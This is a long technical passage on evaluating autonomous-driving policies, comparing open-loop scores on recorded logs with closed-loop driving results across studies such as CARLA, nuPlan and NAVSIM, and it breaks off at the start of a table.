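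An error grows exponentially when the policy responds to an offset by increasing it. Suppose the policy makes any sideways offset 10% larger at every step and takes ten steps a second. A car that starts one centimetre off its path will be 80 centimetres off after 4.6 seconds (46 steps), and touching the lane line. In a test on recorded data, the same fault at a one-centimetre offset would add a millimetre of error per step.

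The proof uses two physical systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner is controlling, so copying the expert accurately risks destabilising it. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in simulations. They also found that plain copying works if the expert's drives are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is a good argument for recording some imperfect driving.

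### Judging a policy from other people's drives

Statisticians have long wanted to evaluate one way of acting from data gathered under another, for example a new medical treatment rule from old patient records. In machine learning this is called off-policy evaluation. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, describe a standard method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded outcomes that the new policy would have made more likely. For n recorded drives, the estimate is

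V = (1/n) · Σ ρ_i G_i, with ρ_i = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

G_i is the score of drive i, π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation s, and π_b(a | s) is the probability that the recorded drivers took it. The product runs over all the steps of the drive. The method needs no model of how the road or the traffic responds, because the probabilities of those responses are the same whoever is driving and cancel out.

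Suppose that in 100 recorded drives through the construction zone described earlier, the driver kept to the middle of the lane in 80 and moved left in 20. Sixty of the 80 got through without braking hard, as did 19 of the 20. A new policy would move left 80% of the time, so each drive that stayed in the middle gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each drive that moved left gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated share of drives without hard braking under the new policy is (60 × 0.25 + 19 × 4)/100 = 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the recorded drivers.

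If a policy always passes 30 centimetres closer to the cones than any of the recorded drivers did, every recorded drive gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero whether the policy would hit every cone or none. The method works only if the recorded drivers had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same situation, which is called the coverage condition. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) points out that a very small chance is not much better than none, because the variance of the estimate then rises dramatically. If one driver in a thousand had passed that close to the cones, that drive would have a weight of 1,000 and would alone determine the estimate.

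The weights become more extreme on long drives because the ratios multiply. If the policy is 10% more likely than the drivers to take the recorded action at each of 200 steps, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. If it is 10% less likely at each step, the weight is less than a billionth. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that weights each step separately, which helps with the early steps of a drive but not the late ones.

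Driving logs come close to the worst case for this method. A log records one driver's action at each moment, and the exact situation never recurs. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes the extreme failure of coverage as data from a system that always acts the same way in the same situation. Human drivers vary, but researchers have to estimate the probability of each action from the data. Aich and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods have high variance in complex settings and had not yet been adapted to simulators like CARLA.

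### Why more recordings don't settle it

A larger fleet would not fill the gaps if every driver made the same choice. Suppose that the cones block the lane, a van is coming up on the left, and every recorded driver waits for it to pass. The recordings don't show whether the van's driver would have braked for a car that pulled out, and a million more like them wouldn't either. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proves a version of this for a game with three players. One player always makes the same move in the log. The alternative move would score 0.50 on average under one set of rules and 0.55 under another, and no test on the log can identify which rules apply more reliably than a coin toss.

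Real fleets record more variety than this, since some drivers do pull out in front of vans. Reweighting might therefore work for choices on which ordinary drivers differ, such as how closely to follow the car in front. It is much less useful for a bad policy's mistakes, which an evaluation most needs to find, because careful drivers rarely make them on purpose.

Deliberately varied driving would help, but the amount needed grows quickly. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied the harder task of finding a good policy from data collected by a policy fixed in advance, in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Even if that fixed policy is the best one for collecting data, the number of drives needed can grow exponentially with their length. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and the data may have to include the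 one that matters. Xiao and colleagues name autonomous driving among the fields where changing the data collection as results come in is impractical or dangerous.

Some statisticians instead drop the situations that the data don't cover, which, as *DOLCE* (2025) notes, typically changes the population that the estimate describes. For a driving policy, this means leaving out the moments when it does something no human did. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) keeps those situations and assumes that outcomes change smoothly, which gives a range instead of a single number. The assumption is reasonable for comfort, since passing ten centimetres closer to the cones should feel only slightly different. It fails for collisions, because a single centimetre can decide whether the car hits something.

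### Taking the car off course on purpose

Developers can also add the missing situations to the recordings, for example by injecting noise while a person drives. Software briefly turns the wheel the wrong way, the driver corrects it, and the developer trains the policy on the correction but not the push. *LaWanle* (2026) describes DAgger and recordings of such recoveries as the two standard remedies for compounding errors. The recordings cover only pushes that are safe to give, so they include many half-metre drifts on quiet roads but no swerves towards a lorry.

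Developers can also collect examples of recovery without pushing the car off course. Extra cameras on the left and right of the car film the road at the same time as the middle one. The picture from a camera 50 centimetres to the right looks much like the view from a car that has drifted that far. The developer pairs this picture with a path that leads back to the one the human drove. At 20 metres per second, returning within two seconds means turning about 0.7 degrees to the left. Gao and colleagues did something similar in software, training on 70,000 recorded moments with the car shifted by up to a metre or turned by a few degrees. Without these examples, their policy's closed-loop score fell by 0.063.

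Developers can also use these examples to test whether the policy plans a way back from a shifted view. But each test covers only one plan from one offset, and a side camera cannot reproduce the two-second lead that Gao and colleagues found before collisions. The path back used for comparison is also computed from a formula, and the other cars still move as they did when the human drove past.

Beyond this, an evaluation needs a simulator, a model of the world that predicts what happens after any action. Engineers can calculate quite accurately how a car moves when it steers or brakes. Predicting what the cameras would see from the new position is harder, and predicting how other people would react is hardest. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem. The recordings can't show whether the van at the cones would brake, so whoever builds the simulator has to choose.

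## Checking whether an offline score predicts driving

Log tests are so much cheaper than simulation that an offline score would still be worth having if it usually put policies in the right order. The T²ε bound covers the worst case, and real policies may stay far from it. Researchers can measure how well an offline score predicts driving in four steps:

1. Train many policies that differ in design, training data or training method.
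2. Score every policy on the same logs.
3. Let every policy drive the same routes, in a simulator or on a road, and score the driving.
4. Calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree.

### Measuring agreement between two scores

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation coefficient. If x_i is the offline score of policy i, y_i is its driving score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies, then

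r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

The correlation coefficient r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. An offline error should fall as driving improves, so a useful one has an r close to −1. Researchers often drop the minus sign, and the values below do the same unless the error rises as driving improves.

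Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the policies. If d_i is the difference between policy i's places in the two rankings, and there are n policies and no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

The two coefficients can differ widely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners that other teams had tested in both open and closed loop. The Driving Score in the table is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

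| Planner | L2 error on recordings | Driving Score (out of 100) | Place by error | Place by driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 1 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 2 | 2 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 3 | 5 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 4 | 1 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 5 | 4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 6 | 3 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 7 | 7 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 48, so ρ = 1 − 288/336 = 0.14. Wang and colleagues give 0.36, which does not follow from their own numbers. The Pearson coefficient is 0.60, but almost entirely because TCP is worst on both measures by a wide margin. Without TCP, the coefficient is 0.11 in the wrong direction. Almost any offline score can identify a very bad policy, but developers usually have to choose between fairly good ones.

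A correlation is easier to interpret when converted to the chance of ranking two policies correctly. If offline and driving scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the offline score puts two randomly chosen policies in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 63% for r = 0.39, 74% for r = 0.69 and 78% for r = 0.77, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Forty-five networks that steer

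In the founding study, from 2018, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open-source simulator with virtual towns, traffic and weather. The networks differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the number of cameras that recorded it, the number of layers, the training loss and several other settings. Each network received an image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and output a steering angle. A program with full knowledge of the simulated world controlled the pedals.

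Each network attempted 25 trips at each of 11 stages of its training, and its success rate at each stage was the share of trips it completed. The main results come from a town and a type of weather that were not in the training data.

The first offline measure was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. On recordings from a single forward-facing camera, the standard test at the time, its correlation with the success rate was only 0.39. The correlation rose to 0.54 on recordings in which noise had pushed the car off course and the expert had steered back. With images from three cameras, two of them angled 30 degrees to the sides, it reached 0.77. As with the shifted views described earlier, the score then partly measures whether the network would steer back on course.

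Developers don't always have such recordings, so Codevilla and colleagues also tried other measures on the single-camera data.

| Offline measure | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute steering error | 0.61 |
| Absolute error multiplied by the car's speed | No better than absolute error |
| The same, added up over several time steps | No better than absolute error |
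| Quantized classification error: how often the network confuses left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error: how often the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |

Squared error does worst because a few large deviations dominate it, while the two measures at the bottom only count how often the network is wrong. Surprisingly, adding up errors over several steps didn't help, even though this should catch a steady drift like the half-degree one described earlier. But even a summed error doesn't show whether the network would correct the drift.

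Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, and their plots of steering over time looked much alike. The first had trained with squared error on images from the forward camera, the second with absolute error on images from three cameras. The first crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the second completed most of its trips. The plot did show the first network making one large mistake in a turn, but the mistake was so brief that it hardly changed the average error.

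Codevilla and colleagues then imitated a developer's work by varying one setting at a time and checking whether the version with the best offline score also drove best. They did this for six settings in each of two towns. The version with the best squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, and the version with the best thresholded relative error did so in 10. The table shows two of the settings, tested in the town where the networks had trained. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise its data.

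| Setting varied | Version | Squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding against memorising | Strong dropout | 0.0007 | 76% |
| | Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% |
| | Strong dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 88% |
| | None | 0.0014 | 92% |
| Training data | 25 hours | 0.0007 | 76% |
| | 5 hours | 0.0005 | 60% |
| | 1 hour | 0.0025 | 44% |
| | 0.2 hours | 0.0086 | 44% |

In the upper half, squared error ranks the four versions in reverse order of how well they drive, while thresholded relative error ranks them correctly. The versions succeeded on only 19 to 23 of 25 trips, a narrow range, so chance may have contributed. In the lower half, error mostly falls and driving mostly improves as the amount of data grows.

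Some of the disagreement comes from the driving test itself. For a network that completes half its trips on average, a success rate from 25 trips has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the networks' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect offline measure would correlate with the measured rates at only 20/√(20² + 10²) = 0.89. Different measures of driving are also imperfectly correlated with each other. The success rate correlated at 0.77 with the distance driven between infractions, but that distance correlated at only 0.44 with the average share of the route covered.

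The study has other limits. The networks only steered, so the study leaves out late braking and hesitation. For each offline measure, Codevilla and colleagues dropped the half of the results that scored worst on it. This focuses the comparison on the choices developers face, but it means different measures were judged on somewhat different networks. The 11 stages of one network's training also resemble each other, so the plots contain far fewer independent results than points. The team expected the weak correlation to carry over to real roads but was less sure about the details.

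### Longer routes and an error weighted by uncertainty

In 2025, Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies that controlled speed as well as steering. They made 82 versions of TransFuser, a network that combines camera and lidar data, by swapping its image-processing part, removing the lidar from some versions, saving the networks every ten passes through the training data, and applying 10 to 30% dropout while some versions were driving. The policies drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres in several towns, and the main measure was the Driving Score.

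The two measures that had done best on single-camera data in 2018 did much worse. Quantized classification error had a correlation of 0.22 with the Driving Score, and thresholded relative error 0.56. The final displacement error of the planned path did better than both. Aich and colleagues suspect that the older measures succeeded in 2018 because the tests were so simple. Their own choice of threshold may also have contributed. They counted steering as left or right only beyond half of the full range, which a car rarely reaches outside tight turns, so quantized classification error would miss most mistakes.

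Their own measure gives more weight to the moments when the policy is unsure. They ran the policy several times on the same recorded moment, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If the outputs varied a lot, they treated the policy as uncertain. With u_i as the variance of the outputs at moment i, and L_t(i) as the error of type t (for example absolute or squared) at that moment, the uncertainty-weighted error (UWE) over N moments is

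UWE = Σ_t β_t · (1/N) Σ_i u_i^γ · L_t(i).

The exponent γ controls how much uncertainty counts, and the weights β_t combine the different types of error.

Suppose two policies each have an average error of 0.1 over ten moments, nine on a straight road and one at a junction. One policy is off by 0.1 everywhere. The other is perfect on the straight road and off by 1.0 at the junction. Both have a variance of 0.01 on the straight road and 0.5 at the junction. With γ = 1 and a single type of error, the UWE is 0.0059 for the first policy and 0.05 for the second. The UWE is therefore higher for the dangerous policy, even though the average errors are equal. However, it gives little weight to errors a policy makes confidently.

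UWE had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, 0.08 higher than the best older measure. It also correlated more strongly with the other driving measures, such as collisions and success rate. The paper describes the weights β_t as "optimized" but reports no separate group of policies for choosing them. If the team chose the weights that worked best on these 82 policies, 0.69 is too high an estimate of the correlation on new ones. Choosing the weights on half the policies and testing them on the other half would have checked this.

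The gain is also small for this number of policies. If the 82 policies were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79, which includes the value for the best older measure. This interval somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparing the two measures, because both were tested on the same policies. But many of the 82 are versions of the same network, which makes the true interval wider.

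The way the policies were created raises another concern. Versions that drove with more dropout presumably drove worse, and dropout also makes outputs more variable, so u might partly reflect how much dropout the team had applied to each network. Aich and colleagues came close to testing this by using the uncertainty from one fixed network for every policy. The correlation was 0.67 with one fixed network and 0.73 with another, so the measure doesn't depend on each policy's own variability. Estimating uncertainty from a group of separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80 but took more computation.

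They also tested the approach on two small physical vehicles. One was an indoor robot that drove on a level floor under constant lighting and encountered traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path. The other was the remote-controlled car mentioned earlier, which drove a longer route on an uneven pedestrian plaza. The offline score was a single uncertainty-weighted error in steering and throttle, so they had no mix of error types to tune. Indoors, this score had the highest correlation with all five driving measures. On the plaza, it had the highest correlation with success rate, but unweighted error predicted the Driving Score better. The evidence for uncertainty weighting is therefore weaker on the plaza, which is the more realistic setting.

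### A real car on a country lane

Few researchers have made the comparison with a full-size car. Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, tested six steering policies on a 250-metre private lane at 10 km/h, with no other traffic. Five had learned to steer in a simulator, and four of these used different methods to cope with real camera images. The sixth kept the wheel straight. The researchers measured driving by the distance covered per intervention by the safety driver.

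The offline test compared the policies' steering, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a human's on about 19,000 recorded frames. Nearly all of these frames show almost straight driving, so a second, balanced error gave equal weight to eight groups of frames, sorted by steering angle.

| Policy | Average error | Balanced error | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel kept straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 |
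| Matching the network's internal features | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 |
| Training on simulated images made to look real | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 |
| Translating images and learning to steer together | 0.081 | 0.087 | No intervention in 3 km |
| Making real images look simulated while driving | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 |
| No adaptation | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 |

The policy that ignored the camera had the lowest average error but needed an intervention every 23 metres. The only policy that could drive the lane had more than four times that average error. Both offline errors were highest for the two worst policies, which raised the rank correlations with driving performance across all six to 0.49 for average error and 0.71 for balanced error. Among the other four, policies with lower average error tended to drive worse, with a rank correlation of 0.8, and balanced error had a rank correlation of zero with driving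 performance.

The team tested only six policies and ended the tests after one lap for the five that needed frequent help, so the distances of 9 to 28 metres are rough. But the difference between 28 metres and three kilometres is too large to be due to chance.

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues also scored three existing networks on real dashboard videos. The best and worst networks were 90.4% and 90.0% accurate on straight stretches, but 50.7% and 32.4% accurate in turns. Balancing the frames makes the difference in turns visible, but it adds no views from a car that has gone off course.

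### Identical driving, different open-loop scores

With the nuPlan benchmark, researchers could compare both kinds of score on a much larger set of real scenes. Its planners receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so rendering cannot cause any disagreement between the scores. The open-loop score combines errors in position and heading up to eight seconds ahead. The closed-loop score covers a 15-second simulated drive and combines collisions, road limits, progress, speed and comfort.

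The simplest serious planner on nuPlan is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that follows the middle of the lane and sets the acceleration to

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²).

Here v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the desired gap, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. When Karnchanachari and colleagues introduced the benchmark's baselines, IDM scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop with non-reactive traffic. UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 0.90 and 0.68. They cautioned that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, where a similar formula controls the other vehicles, but it also beat UrbanDriver in non-reactive traffic. A planner that only drove straight at constant speed came last on every score, so open-loop scores could at least identify a very poor planner.

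Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) examined the disagreement on 1,118 nuPlan scenes in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. All scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network; receives only the lane centre and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
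| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion as input | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that choose among 15 paths | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned change after two seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with non-reactive traffic is −0.89, although a higher value is better on both. PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score even though it receives no information about other road users. When a version of PDM-Open without the lane centre was given the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 but its reactive closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38, which fits the copycat problem. Dauner and colleagues suggest that PlanCNN drove best among the learned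 planners because it doesn't receive the car's own motion.

Making IDM drive worse can also raise its open-loop score. Lowering its maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² increased the score from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. At 0.1 m/s², a car starting from a standstill reaches at most 5.4 km/h by the end of a 15-second scene. In another example, IDM stayed safely on the road but received a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

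The clearest evidence comes from comparing two planners, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid. PDM-Closed generates 15 paths from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each against a simple forecast of the traffic, and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a small network that adjusts only the waypoints more than two seconds ahead, moving them closer to the human's likely path. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the two planners drive identically, yet the open-loop score is 42 for PDM-Closed and 84 for PDM-Hybrid. When the network was allowed to change the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose slightly, to 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

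A preliminary version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The competition averaged the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores. By the table's figures, the change from PDM-Closed to PDM-Hybrid raised this average from 76 to 90 without affecting the driving. The second-placed team scored 87. All the leading entries combined a learned prediction with rules that checked or corrected it.

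The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. PDM-Closed selects its path with criteria very similar to those nuPlan uses for scoring, which probably raises its score, and it never changes lanes. Recorded objects can also appear suddenly in front of a simulated car that drives faster than the human did. These weaknesses make the closed-loop score of 93 less impressive, but they can't explain why the same way of driving received open-loop scores of both 42 and 84. Dauner and colleagues recommend limiting open-loop scores to the first two seconds or so and not using them as the main measure of planning.

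### Failures that fall with the training loss

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a quite different result from Waymo. The team trained 84 models with the same design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. The models receive the road layout, traffic lights and the tracks of nearby road users, and predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. They predict this movement as a sequence of small steps, much as a language model predicts words.

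The training loss, called cross-entropy, is low when a model gives high probability to the movement that followed. A model can divide its probability between the branches of a fork, so it gains nothing by aiming between them, as it could with a displacement error. For each of seven computing budgets, the team worked out the best balance of model size and data. The loss and displacement errors both fell steadily as the budget grew.

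For the closed-loop test, the models were briefly trained further to plan only for the ego vehicle and follow a given route. Each simulated drive lasted 30 seconds, with ten decisions a second. The traffic combined log replay with learned models that could react. At each step, the policy generated 128 paths and chose one that was close to the others on average, with a bonus for progress. The car then drove the first tenth of a second of the chosen path.

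A drive counted as a failure in any of three cases:

- The car made significantly more progress than the human driver.
- It made significantly less progress than the human driver.
- It caused a collision.

The number of failures fell as the training budget grew, following a curve similar to the loss curve. Baniodeh and colleagues concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, but noted that their budgets didn't cover a wide enough range to establish an exact law.

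Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from what the human did, so the slower car in KE:SAI's example would probably fail even though it drives safely. A model trained to predict human movements should get better at matching human progress, so part of the agreement between the two scores follows from how failure is defined. The published result gives only the total for all three kinds, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from fewer collisions. The team also adjusted each model's progress bonus so that all the models were about equally assertive, apparently using the same scenes as the final count.

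Other work suggests that the improvement isn't only a product of the definition. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy human drivers on increasing amounts of Waymo's public data. They measured collisions, leaving the road and progress separately, and all three measures improved until they levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports better open-loop and closed-loop results with more data, although its two tests did not use fully matching scenes.

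However, the networks with better averages had not necessarily learned to handle danger. When Jeon and colleagues removed random vehicles from the scenes, which should have made driving easier, the policies drove worse. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to extract from a network's internal activity its predictions of where other vehicles would go. In near-collisions, the information about the critical vehicle appeared too late.

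### Why both results can hold

Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each study compared. Earlier studies compared planners that differed in architecture, size and training objective, and any of these differences can lower the offline error without improving the driving. Waymo's models differed only in scale.

Suppose one family of policies plans from the surroundings. Three versions of increasing size have errors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 metres and fail in 20, 15 and 10 of 100 drives. Another family also receives the car's past positions and learns to continue its current motion. Its three versions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 metres and fail in 40, 35 and 30 of 100 drives. Within each family, versions with lower errors fail less often. Across all six policies, the correlation between error and failures is −0.58, so lower errors go with more failures, because continuing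 the current motion lowers the second family's errors but makes it drive worse.

Waymo proposed this explanation but did not test it. A test would need at least two model families with different architectures in the same simulator. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing that the relationship does not hold across architectures, but it did not compare them.

The older studies only partly support the explanation. Codevilla's networks were all variants of one basic design, and so were Aich's, yet the correlations were still modest, so a shared architecture is not enough to ensure a strong correlation. The 2018 results suggest that it matters which setting changes. More training data mostly lowered the error and improved the driving, whereas dropout, which changes how a network learns from the same data, improved one and worsened the other.

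On this evidence, a team has some reason to trust a falling offline loss if it only adds data and computing power to one design and has confirmed in closed-loop tests that lower loss goes with better driving for that design. If the team changes the inputs, loss function or architecture, it needs to check again. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic for any claim about a planner.

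Training directly on the offline score is even riskier, because the policy can learn whatever raises the score. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes closed-loop studies in which planners fine-tuned on open-loop rewards gave up safety margin to make more progress. It also cites a case in which gains in the score turned into losses when a different interface executed the plans.

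## Short simulations from recorded scenes

Closed-loop tests on nuPlan take fairly little compute because its planners don't use camera images. A policy that uses camera images needs new ones after every step, and producing them takes a lot of compute. NAVSIM avoids this by having the policy plan only once, from recorded images.

### One plan, followed for four seconds

In *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy receives images from up to eight cameras, a lidar scan, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction (left, straight or right). The direction is based on the layout of the route ahead, so unlike the nuScenes command, it doesn't reveal the human's later path. The policy returns a path for the next four seconds. Ten times a second, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of the car's motion computes its new position. The simulation runs on a map seen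 from above, where the other road users are rectangles that repeat their recorded movements.

The software then calculates five sub-scores.

| Sub-score | Value | Role in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | Multiplier |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 | Multiplier |
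| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a reference planner covers safely | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 | Weight 5 |
| Comfort (C) | 0 if the car accelerates or jerks too hard, otherwise 1 | Weight 2 |

The reference planner is the rule-based PDM-Closed, which also gives the PDM Score its name:

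PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Suppose a plan is safe and smooth but covers only 60% of the reference distance. Its score is (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83. Another plan covers the full distance but crosses the edge of the road. Its DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0 regardless of the other terms. A policy's result is its average score over all scenes.

The formula also ranks the two plans in KE:SAI's example correctly. The car that swerves off the road at 100 km/h scores 0, while the car that stays in its lane at 70 km/h scores 0.875 if the reference distance is the distance covered at 100 km/h.

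Across the unfiltered data, a plan that keeps the current speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, and the human drivers scored 91. NAVSIM's developers removed the easy scenes, in which this constant-speed plan scored above 80. They also removed scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 80, because such a low score often points to faulty labels. On the 12,000 test scenes that remained, the constant-speed plan scored 20.6 and the human drivers 94.8. A small network without cameras, much like Ego-MLP, scored 65.6, while four planners with cameras scored between 83.4 and 84.0. On nuScenes such a network had matched the camera-based planners, so the filtering and the new score made the advantage of using cameras measurable.

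To check the PDM Score against driving, the developers ran 151 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator on 396 scenes. For each of the five types of planner, the PDM Score agreed with the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to four, and when planners made two plans a second instead of ten. Both changes make the closed-loop test more like a single plan. The PDM Score therefore seems to miss effects that build up over time, which is consistent with the T²ε bound.

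The score also ignores collisions from behind. If the policy at the construction zone pulls out in front of the van and the replayed van hits the back of the car, the plan loses no points. The rule makes some sense, because a replayed van can't brake, and without the rule a policy might lose points just for driving more slowly than the human did. But a policy could learn from such scores that it doesn't need to look behind before changing lanes.

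### Rendering the views in advance

Each NAVSIM plan starts exactly where the human driver was, so the score says nothing about whether a policy can recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second round of planning from positions the human never reached. The method, now part of NAVSIM, has four steps:

1. Before any test, software builds a 3D model of each scene from the recording, using a technique called Gaussian splatting. It renders views around the point the human reached after four seconds, every half metre up to two metres to either side and every five metres along the road. Each view also gets a plausible heading, speed and recent motion from similar human drives.
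2. The policy plans from the original images, and software simulates and scores the plan. Vehicles around the car now react to it, using the IDM formula.
3. The policy plans from each of the rendered views, and software simulates and scores these plans in the same way.
4. Software averages the scores from step 3, giving the most weight to views near the point where the plan in step 2 ended, and multiplies the average by the score from step 2.

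If d_i is the distance between view i and that end point, s₁ the score from step 2 and s_i the score from view i, then

score = s₁ · Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−d_i² / 2σ²) and σ² = 0.1.

Suppose the policy that passes the cones 30 centimetres closer than the human did now has the cones on its right. Its first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.3 metres to the right of the human's position. The three rendered views are 0, 0.5 and 1 metre to the right, and with distances in metres their weights are 41%, 53% and 6%. If the policy scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0 from these views, the weighted average is 0.58 and the final score is 0.53. A policy that steers back equally well from all three views, scoring 0.9 from each, would get a final score of 0.81.

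Because the weights fall off so quickly, a policy loses very few points for failing in a situation that its own first plan would not have led to. The test also uses an extended PDM Score, which adds checks for red lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The score drops a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry, but it can also excuse a mistake that the human made too.

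Cao and colleagues compared the result with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for a single round of planning. By the conversion used in the previous section, this raises the chance of putting two planners in the right order from 81% to 85%. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with only a quarter of the rendered views. Displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results.

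A scene on the public leaderboard has an average of 12 rendered views besides the recorded one, so the policy plans about 13 times, compared with 80 times in an eight-second drive at ten plans a second. Building the 3D model takes one to two hours per scene, but it only has to be done once for all policies.

The planners behind the 0.89 correlation used exact positions and maps, not images, so the correlation doesn't show that the rendered images are good enough. Cao and colleagues tested the images separately with LTF, a version of TransFuser that uses only cameras. LTF scored 62.3 on real images from the recorded positions, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, and 44.2 on rendered images from the shifted positions. It recognised roads and vehicles almost equally well in both sets of rendered images, so the shifted position probably caused most of the drop.

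The closed-loop benchmark, nuPlan, also shares several parts with the test it is supposed to check. Both use IDM for the traffic and score drives in much the same way. According to *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025), IDM vehicles cannot react to a car in the next lane, and such passive traffic can hide a planner's faults and bias the rankings. The test's correlation with nuPlan therefore partly reflects nuPlan's own weaknesses. Cao and colleagues do not claim a correlation with real cars.

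The second round exposes problems that the first does not. On the leaderboard in March 2026, DrivoR kept to its lane in 94.8% of plans from the recorded positions and in 56.0% of plans from the shifted ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because some of the shifted positions are well away from the middle of the lane. DrivoR's overall score was 54.5, compared with 93.7 on the original NAVSIM test. PDM-Closed came first with 56.6, but it had the advantage of being given the exact position of everything in the scene.

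### Eight planners with both kinds of score

Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners that teams had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA with reactive traffic. The Driving Scores below come from a more lenient protocol than those in the earlier table of seven planners, which is why Hydra-NeXt scores higher here.

| Planner | PDM Score | Progress | No at-fault collision | Driving Score | Place by PDM Score | Place by driving |
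|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
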